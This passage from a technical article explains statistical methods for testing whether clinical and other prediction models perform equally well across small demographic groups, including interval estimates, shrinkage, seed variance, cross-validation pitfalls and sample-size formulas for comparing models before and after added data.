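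They compared five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two. The two kinds of interval differed most for the true positive rate, the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom the model identifies. For both race and age, the uncorrected interval excluded zero, so an analyst would have reported a real difference between groups, but the double-corrected interval included zero.

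The test set is large, but the true positive rate counts only the high earners in each group, and few of the 15 oldest people would be high earners. An interval that includes zero can also include large differences, so the result does not show that the model works equally well for everyone. Lum and colleagues also warn that small measured differences don't guarantee a fair system.

### Testing one group's score

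The variance describes all the groups together, so a hospital can't use it to find which group the model serves badly. Briscoe and colleagues propose a test for one group at a time, the Metric Alignment Trial for Checking Homogeneity (MATCH). The analyst picks a reference group and takes its accuracy as the true rate *p*. If the model were equally accurate for a smaller group of *n* people, the number of correct predictions for that group would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a score at or below the one observed.

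In their example, the reference accuracy is 75% and the model gets 80 of 100 cases right in the other group. At the reference accuracy, the expected number of correct cases is 75, with a standard deviation of 4.33. With a standard adjustment for whole numbers, 80 is 1.27 standard deviations above the expected number. This is higher than about 90% of the results that chance would produce, but chance still produces results this high too often for 80 to show a real difference.

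The test gives stronger evidence of a gap for hospital 443, where the worst group's accuracy of 0.583 probably means seven right out of 12. If the model were as accurate for these 12 patients as for the best group (0.912), it would get seven or fewer right in only about one test set in 400. So 12 patients can be enough to detect a very large gap.

Two adjustments weaken this result. First, the MATCH test treats the reference rate as exact, and Briscoe and colleagues leave its uncertainty to future work. If the best group has about 200 patients, the standard error of its rate is 2 points, and if the true rate is 87%, the probability rises from 0.25% to 1.3%. Second, the 12 patients drew attention because their score was the lowest of about four groups. The Bonferroni correction for testing several groups multiplies these probabilities by four, giving a range of 1% to 5%.

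Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, change the method according to the size of the group. They mostly study the difference between the share of a group that receives a favorable prediction and the share of everyone else who does. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Count four kinds of people: those with and without a favorable prediction, inside and outside the group.
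2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the usual interval based on a bell curve.
3. Otherwise, add one imaginary person to each count. This is a flat prior, a starting assumption that favors no particular result.
4. Draw many sets of plausible true shares from the resulting probability distribution, calculate the difference for each, and keep the middle 95%.
5. Report a difference only if the interval excludes zero.

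The table shows four groups from the Adult data. The intervals, in percentage points, are for the difference in the share of people the model predicts to earn more than $50,000.

| Group | People | Usual interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
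| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For the group of two people, the usual interval is only about one point wide and seems to prove a large difference. It is this narrow because the model predicted a low income for both people, so the formula estimates the group's uncertainty as zero. The bootstrap gives the same interval. The Bayesian interval is 68 points wide and includes zero. The usual and Bayesian intervals nearly agree when the group has 210 people.

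The main assumption is the prior, which matters a lot in tiny groups. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with one based on the training data, the interval for the group of two shrank to between −24.0 and +1.4. The cutoff of 30 matters less. Across 20 splits of the Adult data, the procedure reported 1,159 differences with a cutoff of 1, 1,098 with 10 and 1,097 with 30.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how extreme a small group's results must be before any test can detect a difference. If half of the population gets an unfavorable prediction, at least nine people in a group of ten must get one. If 90% of the population does, the group needs at least 35 people, even if all of them get unfavorable predictions.

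The same limit applies to accuracy. Suppose the model is 90% accurate overall and a hospital tests it on seven Black patients. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level would detect lower accuracy only if the model got at least four of the seven wrong. If its true accuracy for Black patients were 70%, the test would detect the gap only 13% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" in such a small group is therefore almost no evidence that the model works equally well for that group.

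### Auditing many groups at once

A hospital that tests 48 groups at the 5% level should expect between two and three false alarms even if the model is equally good for all of them. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish two tasks that need different protection against such errors. An auditor who certifies that a model is good enough for certain groups should rarely make even one mistake, while an auditor who flags groups for further investigation can accept a few wrong flags.

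To certify groups, they calculate limits that hold for all groups at the same time. They resample the whole test set many times. For each resample, they find how far each group's result moved from its measured value, scale the movements by group size so that tiny groups don't dominate, and record the largest. For 95% limits, they set every group's margin using the value that 95% of these largest movements stay below. The bootstrap works here because it only estimates how far measurements stray. The resampled accuracies never replace the measured ones, so resampling doesn't add a second round of noise to the estimate.

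The guarantee holds for large test sets. In one simulation of 90% limits, all the limits were correct at once in 81% to 86% of trials with 100 to 400 test cases, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. A hospital with 400 test patients would therefore have somewhat less protection than the stated 90%.

To flag groups, the auditor calculates a p-value for each one, the probability of measuring a disparity at least as large as the observed one if the true disparity were no larger than an allowed amount. The auditor then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 48 groups and a target of 10% false flags, this means comparing the smallest p-value with 1/48 of 10%, the second smallest with 2/48 of 10%, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

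They applied this to 6,781 defendants whom COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, had rated for risk of reoffending. They compared false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a rate at least 5 points above average. Among African-American defendants, it traced the disparity mainly to the younger ones, which a comparison of races alone could not show.

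Groups may overlap, as women and Black women do, if each case is scored as either right or wrong, as with accuracy. But the theory assumes that each group's share of the test set stays fixed as the test set grows, so it offers little assurance for a group with seven patients.

The allowed amount matters for large groups too, because with enough data a test against a gap of exactly zero will detect differences too small to affect anybody. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops separate tests for certifying that a gap exceeds the allowed amount and for early warning. In large samples, the certification test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The rate reaches 5% only if the true gap equals the allowed amount, and falls toward zero if the gap is smaller.

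The early-warning tests allow more false alarms to miss fewer real violations. With the settings in their simulations, the more sensitive one gives a false alarm 12.6% of the time when the gap equals the allowed amount, and 5% of the time when it is smaller. The 5% comes from a part of the test that compares two halves of the same group, which gives no information about that group's gap. An ordinary one-sided test with the same 12.6% false alarm rate at the allowed amount would detect more real violations, so an auditor who wants early warnings could use a less strict version of an ordinary test.

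### Borrowing strength from other groups

The tests so far use only a group's own cases to measure its accuracy. Another approach, which statisticians call borrowing strength, pulls the estimate for a small group toward the results of other groups. In its simplest form,

estimate = *w* · group's own score + (1 − *w*) · overall score, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *λ*)

Here *n* is the number of test cases in the group, and *λ* controls how strongly the estimate moves toward the overall score. *MESD* (2026) uses this formula to compare how stable explanations of a model's predictions are across small groups.

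The best *λ* is roughly the variance of a single test case divided by the variance of true accuracy across groups, which the corrected variance estimates. If accuracy is around 90%, a single case has a variance of 0.09. If true accuracies differ between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 0.0025, and *λ* is 36. A group of 12 patients then gets a weight of 0.25 on its own score. If the corrected variance is zero, *λ* is infinite and every group gets the overall score, even if the zero is due to noise.

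The table uses *λ* = 36, an overall accuracy of 90% and a group of 12 patients. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Group's true accuracy | Typical error of its own score | Average blended estimate | Typical error of blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10.3 points | 88.8% | 4.6 points |
| 60% | 14.1 points | 82.5% | 22.8 points |

Borrowing from the other groups cuts the error by more than half for a group that resembles them. For a group on which the model performs very badly, it makes the error much larger and hides most of the problem. The formula assumes that groups' accuracies cluster around a common value, and the group that breaks this assumption is the one an auditor most needs to find. With 360 test patients instead of 12, the average estimate for the second group would be 62.7%, close to the true value.

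Briscoe and colleagues propose a similar method, cross-prior smoothing, which adds imaginary cases to a group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions, in the proportions found among everyone outside the group. Adding between 5 and 20 cases worked well. In their small samples of COMPAS and census data, the smoothed estimates had a lower average squared error than the raw estimates for all 15 measures.

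Their COMPAS example also shows that smoothing can hide real differences. They use Black defendants as a hard case because the tool's results for them differ from those for other defendants. From the shares they report, COMPAS was right for 62% of Black defendants and 70% of others. With 10 real Black defendants and 10 imaginary ones based on the other defendants, the smoothed accuracy would average 66%, which hides half of the 8-point difference. Briscoe and colleagues argue that the other defendants are still a better starting point than assuming all four outcomes are equally likely, which would imply an accuracy of 50%. They recommend the method only when the other groups have at least 100 cases and there is reason to think those groups are informative.

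Regression models borrow data from other groups more selectively. A model might estimate one effect for each race and one for each age band, so that the estimate for Black patients over 80 draws on other Black patients and other patients over 80. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that its regression was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups. A regression that only adds these effects together would miss a problem confined to one combination, such as Black patients over 80. The paper proposes goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the chosen structure fits the data, but they would be unlikely to detect a misfit in a combination with only a handful of patients.

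Analysts of clinical trials have a similar problem when they estimate a drug's effect in 10 to 30 groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that suggests shrunken estimates can predict results better than separate estimates for each group. The paper distinguishes models that handle one trait, such as sex, at a time from models that estimate the effects for all traits together.

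A cautious hospital can publish the group's own score, with its interval, alongside the blended estimate. If the two are far apart, readers can see that the reassuring blended estimate is based mostly on other patients.

### Leaving small groups out

Many analysts drop small groups. New York City, which requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, allows a limited version of this. The audit divides the share of applicants selected in each group by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. Under *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants in the category, and the rate at which the tool selected them or gave them high scores.

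New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) added the exclusion after public comments (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, DCWP, 2023). *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the exclusion as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

In the rule's own example of 2,571 applicants, the lowest impact ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of these 17 women, compared with 52.2% of White men. An auditor could omit this ratio because the women make up only 0.7% of the applicants. A federal rule of thumb treats ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, and this is the only combination of sex and race below that line. But if the tool had selected one more of the 17, the ratio would have been 0.90.

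A percentage cutoff is also a poor way to decide whether a group is too small to analyze, because the standard error depends on the number of people in the group. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,999, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be at most 1.1 points. In the rule's second example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of four.

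At hospital 199, a 2% cutoff would remove every group except White patients, because Black patients make up 1.7% of the hospital's patients, the category "Other" 1.9% and Asian patients 0.1%. With only one group left, the accuracy gap would be zero by definition.

Requiring a fixed minimum number of cases can remove just as much. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) requires at least 100 test cases per group in the Adult data, which leaves the table of intersecting groups very sparse. The paper proposes adding synthetic test cases instead, and this gave estimates closer to the groups' true performance than the test data alone did.

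Lum and colleagues object that dropping small groups may further marginalize already marginalized people. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) add in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so a group that is small in a test set may be large in the population. Reporting a small group's size and interval avoids both raising a false alarm and leaving the group out, although it can't make up for the missing patients.

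### Measures that discourage collecting data

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a measure of fairness should not look worse merely because a developer collected more data on a group. They criticize an earlier rule that multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the data and requires the result to stay below a limit. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group, a disparity of 70 points. The result is 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 if it makes up 20%. With a limit of 0.05, the model passes in the first case and fails in the second, although its accuracy for the group is the same in both. A group whose share is below the limit can never make the model fail.

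They tested the rule by retraining models with growing amounts of data from one small group. In the two clearest of the four datasets they discuss, the measured unfairness rose for every small group, but it stayed level or fell when all groups grew in the same proportions. The 2% exclusion could create a similar incentive, since a developer who raises a group's share from 1.9% to 2.1% has another ratio to publish and perhaps explain.

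As alternatives, they propose two measures that set the same accuracy floor for every group instead of requiring equal accuracy. The optimist's measure is the highest floor that the data can't rule out, which is the lowest of the upper ends of the groups' intervals. The pessimist's measure is the highest floor that the data support for every group, which is the lowest of the lower ends. The table shows both for a group with a measured accuracy of 80%.

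| Test cases in the group | Optimist's measure | Pessimist's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 59% |
| 100 | 87% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 78% |

More test cases lower the optimist's measure and raise the pessimist's, so a developer judged by the optimist's measure has a reason to leave a group small. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that both measures tended to rise with more data in experiments on 18 datasets. This is weak evidence, because they calculated accuracy on all members of a group, including those in the training data. A model usually does better on cases it has trained on, so part of the rise would occur even if accuracy on new people stayed the same.

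The pessimist's measure also fails for small groups with perfect scores. Its standard error formula gives zero for a perfect score, so a group with a single patient, correctly classified, counts as having a guaranteed accuracy of 100%. An exact binomial calculation gives a lower limit of 5% for one out of one and 69% for eight out of eight.

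## Measuring whether added data changed the gap

The methods in the previous section evaluate one model. A hospital that has added a data source has two, one trained before the addition and one after, and wants to know whether a group's accuracy, or the gap, really differs between them. If the hospital repeated the whole process, the measured change would vary somewhat each time, for up to three reasons.

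| What varies | How to measure its effect | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Keep both models and draw new test patients | More test patients in the group |
| Training cases | Draw new training patients and retrain | More training patients, or an average over several draws |
| Random seed | Retrain on the same patients with another seed | An average over several seeds |

A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order in which a neural network sees the training cases. The usual confidence interval covers only the variation from test cases, so it leaves out the variation from changing the seed.

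Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, used a design that helps separate these effects. In one procedure, they drew 1,000 records, retrained the model and recalculated the gap, and repeated this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained the model once and redrew only the 1,000 records used to measure the gap. The spread in the second procedure comes from measurement alone, so any extra spread in the first comes from retraining. They found that gaps on standard datasets varied widely.

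### How far retraining moves the gap

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, used a small language model to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained one model on each sample. One measure was the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons that the model correctly identified. At 10,000 and 20,000 biographies, most models identified female surgeons less often than male ones, but some did the reverse. A developer with a single sample of that size could therefore have reported a gap in either direction.

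The experiment can't show how much of this variation came from training, because each sample had its own 70/30 split into training and test biographies, so both sets changed every time. A sample of 10,000 biographies contained 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 would be in the test set. If a model recognizes 30% of surgeons, roughly the rate at this sample size, the test cases alone give the gap a standard error of about 13 points. That is enough to reverse the sign of a moderate gap even if all 50 models were identical.

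Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks on census data 50 times per setup, keeping the training and test cases fixed and changing only the seed. The gap between women and men varied widely between runs, while overall performance varied much less. The variation in the gap remained when they changed only the order of the training cases, but most of it disappeared when they changed only the network's starting weights.

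During training, predictions changed most often for women with high incomes, the smallest group in the data. Ganesh and colleagues also found that one long run could substitute for many runs with less computation, because the gaps at its successive checkpoints had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. This held for small networks whose accuracy had already leveled off. The training cases never changed, so the result doesn't measure the variation that comes from using different ones.

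In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a current type of speech-recognition model to the same 460 hours of recordings with six different seeds. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, ranged over 4.68 points across the seeds, while the 95% interval from the test recordings of one run was 1.76 points wide. Because the range of six runs is typically only about 2.5 standard deviations and a 95% interval spans 3.9, the standard deviation due to the seed was about four times that due to the test sample.

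Validation on held-out recordings similar to the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' error rates there were within 0.04 points of each other. On a more varied public collection, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the held-out recordings did worst here.

When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged the test set for accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed. With 960 hours of more varied training speech, the seed mattered less on most measures, but between 100 and 460 hours of clean speech, its effect on their main measure grew by more than a third. A hospital therefore can't assume that results vary equally between seeds before and after it adds data, and has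 to measure the variation in both cases.

The seed doesn't always matter this much. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found only one dataset, with a 400-row test set, where the seed changed the gaps about as much as the training method did. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), group results varied across 20 seeds only for the smallest group, which had 778 people. That study tested corrections to an existing system's predictions, which may reduce the seed's effect. Standard logistic regression doesn't depend on the seed, so a hospital using it needs to consider only the choice of training and test cases.

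When the seed does matter, Ginjala and colleagues' rule gives the number of runs to plan for each model, at 80% power (the chance of detecting a real change) and 5% significance:

runs per model = 15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds ÷ change to detect)²

If a group's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a change of 5 points takes three runs of each model, and detecting a change of 2 points takes 16. Six runs are enough to estimate only the order of magnitude of the standard deviation.

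### Why repeated cross-validation does not add patients

Many hospital studies use cross-validation because they have few records. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the records into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This makes accuracy estimates for small groups less noisy. At hospital 443, a single test set would include about 13 of the 83 "Other" patients, while cross-validation tests a model on all 83. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error falls from 9.9 points to 3.9.

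Repeating the procedure with new random splits doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other patients any further, because every repetition tests on the same 83 patients. Shen and colleagues calculated their standard errors from five such repetitions, so these errors measure only how much the result depends on the split. If the results of the repetitions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.9 points with five repetitions and 0.2 with 100, but the 3.9 points of uncertainty about other patients remain.

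Even a single round of cross-validation gives error bars that are too narrow. The usual formula treats the errors as independent, but each patient is used for testing once and for training four times, so the errors in different parts are correlated. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a dataset of 90 cases with 1,000 variables each. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. They also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples of the same size better than it estimates the error of the analyst's own model.

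Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked the usual interval on up to 1,850 real datasets for each of three kinds of model. Intervals labeled 95% contained the benchmark value only 55% of the time. The benchmark was itself measured on a held-out half of each dataset, so even a correct interval would have contained it less than 95% of the time. If the benchmark was about as noisy as the estimate, a correct interval would have contained it about 83% of the time, which leaves most of the shortfall unexplained. Roth's best simple remedy, using the standard deviation between the five parts without dividing it by √5, raised the figure from 55% to 87%.

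Comparing two models can be harder still. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, studied the lasso, a linear model that sets small coefficients to zero. Cross-validation intervals were accurate for one lasso model but far too narrow for the difference between two with slightly different settings. The formula gives a very narrow interval when two models are nearly alike, because the difference between their errors barely varies from one test case to the next. But replacing a single training case still shifts that difference. They prove that more data doesn't fix this in their setting, because the instability grows relative to the interval's width as the sample grows.

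Their proof doesn't cover classifiers trained before and after adding data, but these share the hospital's own training records and can be very similar. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) had already warned that the most popular tests for comparing models by cross-validation are not guaranteed to be correct. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, offer a fast bootstrap that estimates the standard error more carefully. For a hospital with enough patients, the simplest solution is a fixed test set that neither model has trained on.

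### How many test cases a change in accuracy needs

Suppose adding a source raises a group's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of cases is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ change²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the hospital tests each model on different patients, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2875, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 cases per model.

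Testing both models on the same patients is more efficient, because patients who are easy or hard for both models cancel out. Each patient scores +1 if the new model corrects an error of the old one, −1 if it introduces an error, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of patients score +1 and 5% score −1. The mean score is 0.05, which is the 5-point gain in accuracy, and the variance is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, so the formula gives 463 patients. The usual version of the formula gives 469, because it sets the significance threshold using the variance under the null hypothesis of no change in accuracy (0.15).

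The saving depends on how often the models disagree. The last column of the table shows how many patients a hospital must test if it draws them at random and the group makes up 3% of patients.

| Test design | Cases from the group | All test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets | 900 for each model | 60,000 |
| Shared test set, models' errors unrelated | 910 | 30,300 |
| Shared test set, 10% become right, 5% wrong | 470 | 15,700 |
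| Shared test set, 6% become right, 1% wrong | 220 | 7,300 |

The 12 eICU hospitals have 33,615 patients in total, so a test set of 15,700 would take almost half of them. Oversampling, which means choosing test patients separately from each group, would reduce the test set to 1,880 patients, with 470 from each of four groups. But the 12 hospitals together have only 306 Asian patients, fewer than the 470 needed.

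Measures that use only some of a group's patients need far more patients. To detect a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of deaths that the model predicts, with the same rates of disagreement, the hospital needs data on 470 deaths in the group. At a death rate of 5.5%, that means about 8,500 patients from the group. If the group makes up 3% of all patients, the hospital needs 285,000 patients in total, which is more than the 200,859 records in the whole eICU database.

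These calculations account only for the noise from sampling test cases, so a significant result means that these two models differ, but the added source may not be the cause. Suppose the source has no effect, but each model's true accuracy for the group varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the group has 470 test cases and the models disagree on 15% of them, comparing one run of each model would show a significant change about 30% of the time.

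### How many a change in the gap needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the gap between two groups under one model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*₁²/*p*₁ + *σ*₂²/(1 − *p*₁)) ÷ (expected gap − tolerated gap)²

Here *n* is the total number of test cases, *p*₁ is the share from the first group, and *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances of a single case in each group. The auditor sets the tolerated gap in advance. *n* is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its *σ*, so equal group sizes aren't always best. The tutorial's test is one-sided but uses the two-sided value of 1.96, so it requires about a quarter more cases than a one-sided test at the 5% level.

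The tutorial doesn't cover how the gap changes from one model to another, but the formula extends to that change because it is also a difference between two groups. When both models are tested on the same set, each *σ*² becomes the variance of the +1, 0 and −1 scores, and the expected change in the gap replaces the difference in the last bracket.

Suppose the worst group improves from 80% to 85% as before, while the best group stays at 90% because 5% of its cases become right and 5% become wrong. The gap falls from 10 points to 5, and the variances are 0.1475 for the worst group and 0.10 for the best. With equal numbers from both groups, the hospital needs about 780 cases from each to detect the change in the gap, compared with 470 to detect the worst group's gain alone. The best split between the groups would reduce the total of 1,550 cases by only about 15. With separate test sets for the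 two models, the total would be about 5,900.

If the hospital draws patients at random and the worst group makes up 3% of them, the total is about 15,800 patients. This is only slightly more than the total needed to measure the worst group's accuracy alone, because the best group has so many cases that it adds almost no noise.

But a useful source usually helps both groups, and the gap changes less than either accuracy. Suppose the worst group gains 5 points and the best group gains 3, with 6% of the best group's cases becoming right and 3% becoming wrong. The gap then narrows by 2 points, and detecting that change takes about 4,600 cases from each group. A study can therefore be large enough to show that the worst group improved but have little chance of showing that the gap narrowed.

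To show that adding the source was harmless, the hospital has to choose the largest loss it would accept and test whether the data rule it out. If the group's true accuracy is unchanged, and 5% of cases switch from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points takes about 310 cases.

### A procedure for comparing the models

The following procedure combines these points.

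1. Before training, write down the groups, the measure, the smallest change that matters and the main comparison. Set each model's cutoff on separate validation patients.
2. Set aside the test patients before training either model, and take them from the hospital where the model will work. Use one record per patient, and keep all of a test patient's other records out of training.
3. Oversample small groups in the test set. When calculating overall accuracy, weight each group by its share of the hospital's patients.
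4. Train both models several times, with new seeds and, if possible, new draws of training patients. Report the spread between runs separately from the interval for the test cases.
5. Compare the two models case by case. For each group, count the patients who became right and those who became wrong. If the models are equally good, a switch is as likely to go one way as the other, so an exact binomial test can show whether the counts are too uneven for chance.
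6. Report all the counts, with an interval for each group's change and for the change in the gap, including the groups that showed nothing.

A hospital that doesn't know in advance which group is worst can identify it on validation patients and then test that group on the fixed test set. It should never pick the worst group from the test results and then test that group on the same patients, because part of the group's apparent gain would be due to chance.

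Alternatively, a study can test every group and correct for the number of tests. With four groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the required 470 cases per group to about 670. The same caution applies to seeds. Roth found that reporting the best of ten seeds, chosen on the test data, raised the AUC by an average of 0.056 on datasets of 1,000 rows, although none of the gain was real.

### When a group has only a dozen cases

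With 12 test patients, this procedure can detect only very large changes. The smallest significant result is six patients becoming right and none becoming wrong, a measured gain of 50 points. If four become right and one becomes wrong, a gain of 25 points, chance alone would produce a result at least that uneven 38% of the time.

The hospital can still report the counts, including how many patients' predictions changed in each direction. Clinicians can review those few cases individually for obvious causes of error, such as a missing laboratory value. An exact interval also rules out extreme values. For example, 12 correct predictions out of 12 are hard to reconcile with a true accuracy below about 74%.

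Patients from the same group at other hospitals can provide a second estimate. Tan and colleagues' counts include 1,795 "Other" patients across the 12 eICU hospitals, enough for a test group of 470. The hospital should report that estimate separately, because it measures the model's performance on other hospitals' patients.

It can also keep running both models on new patients and add them to the comparison, as long as it decides in advance when to stop and test. Checking after every patient and stopping at the first significant result would greatly increase the risk of a false alarm. At hospital 443, where "Other" patients make up 3.2% of the total, reaching 470 of them would take about 14,600 patients, more than five times the 2,580 in its records.
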